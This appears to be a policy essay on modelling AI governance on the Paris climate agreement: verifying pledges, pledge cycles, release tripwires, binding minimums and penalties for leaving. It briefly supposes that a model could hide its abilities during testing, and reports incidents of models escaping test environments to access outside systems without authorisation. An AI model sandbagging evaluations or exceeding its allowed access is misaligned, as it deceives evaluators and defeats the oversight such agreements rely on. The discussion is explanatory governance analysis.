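AI pledges would also be harder to check than climate pledges. Anyone can estimate a country's fossil CO2 from the fuel it burns, but outsiders may not know that a company has trained a new model for internal use. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which says current tests can't certify a system as safe. A model might also hide its abilities during testing, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected a test.

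States could respond by inspecting conduct instead of risk. An inspector can check whether evaluators received the promised four weeks, whether a company reported an incident on time and whether a mock attacker copied the weights. Paris reviewers work within similar limits.

Inspection works only if the inspectors are independent. A company that hires its own auditor, as under the White House Accord, can choose a lenient one. A government could appoint the auditor instead, and another country's safety institute could repeat some of the tests. Rival states would probably resist foreign testing because it might reveal secrets about their most advanced models. Some verification therefore seems feasible among allies, but between the United States and China it might have to begin with incident reports and chip counts.

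### Pledging every five years when models change every few weeks

Leading developers now release models weeks apart. A company that released a new model every two months would release 30 during one five-year Paris cycle, and a pledge based on tests of the first model would be nearly useless by the end.

Shorter pledge cycles are the obvious answer. The White House Accord shows that commitments can move quickly, since the companies have about three months from signing to hire their auditors. But moving quickly is easier for six companies than for a group of governments. Chatham House warns that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that its search for consensus risks weakening agreements to the least that all members will accept.

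Several models would come out between reviews even on a yearly cycle, so triggers matter more than fixed dates. In the invented pledge, a 60-day deadline starts whenever a model reaches the danger threshold in a test. A yearly meeting could then review how states had responded and revise the tests. But somebody has to declare that the trigger has been met, and the developer's government may not want to, so outside evaluators would need the right to notify other states directly.

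### Harm that later pledges can't undo

Pledge and review assumes that countries can learn from weak early efforts and do better next time. That is reasonable for much of what goes wrong with AI. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Other developers can learn from such reports before anything worse happens.

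Relying on later pledges to correct earlier ones is not reasonable when the risk is a catastrophe. No later pledge could bring back the people killed by an engineered virus, or recover a dangerous model's weights after thieves had copied them around the world. *Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis. If so, governments may adopt strict rules only after the disaster those rules should have prevented.

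The best reply is to put a binding minimum beneath the voluntary pledges, leaving states free to promise more. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the IDAIS series of international meetings of AI scientists, proposes that all states adopt at least model registration, disclosure and "tripwires", meaning warning signs that require a response. States could also bar the release of any model that has crossed a tripwire until independent testers have approved its safeguards.

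Companies have already accepted part of the idea. METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The companies themselves decide whether those conditions are met, but a binding minimum would give that decision to a public authority.

A bad rule could also do lasting harm. Lawfare warns that poorly designed AI agreements could undermine the peace, security and prosperity they aim to protect. For example, if careful states stopped their projects while a secretive one continued, the least careful developer might take the lead. This risk is a reason to keep the minimum short and easy to inspect, and to have rival states adopt it at the same time. It doesn't justify relying on pledges alone, since secret projects could continue under those too.

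### Leaving without a penalty

A state can leave the Paris Agreement without a penalty, as the United States did. States could be much more tempted to leave an AI agreement, and would be most likely to do so when its limits began to matter. A year of unrestricted AI development might bring a military or commercial lead, whereas an extra year of burning coal gives a country little advantage over its rivals.

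A notice period would help if the departing state honoured it, though a state that feared falling behind might not. If new models came out every two months, a year's notice would keep the safeguards in place for six more releases and give other countries time to respond.

Josephine Schwab, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends penalising countries outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members, and an AI agreement could make market access depend on membership. IDAIS makes a similar proposal. Members could also stop selling advanced chips to a state that left, or exclude it from shared computing centres.

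Such penalties would work best against countries that depend on others for chips and models. They would be weakest against the United States, whose companies design many of the chips and build many of the models. To punish it, members would have to give up products they want, and the US government could retaliate.

Domestic laws offer some protection because they remain in force when a government leaves an international agreement. An American developer that sells a model in the EU has to follow the AI Act whatever the White House has signed. Companies would have to meet the rules or lose customers. But market rules wouldn't apply to a laboratory that sells nothing abroad, including a military one.
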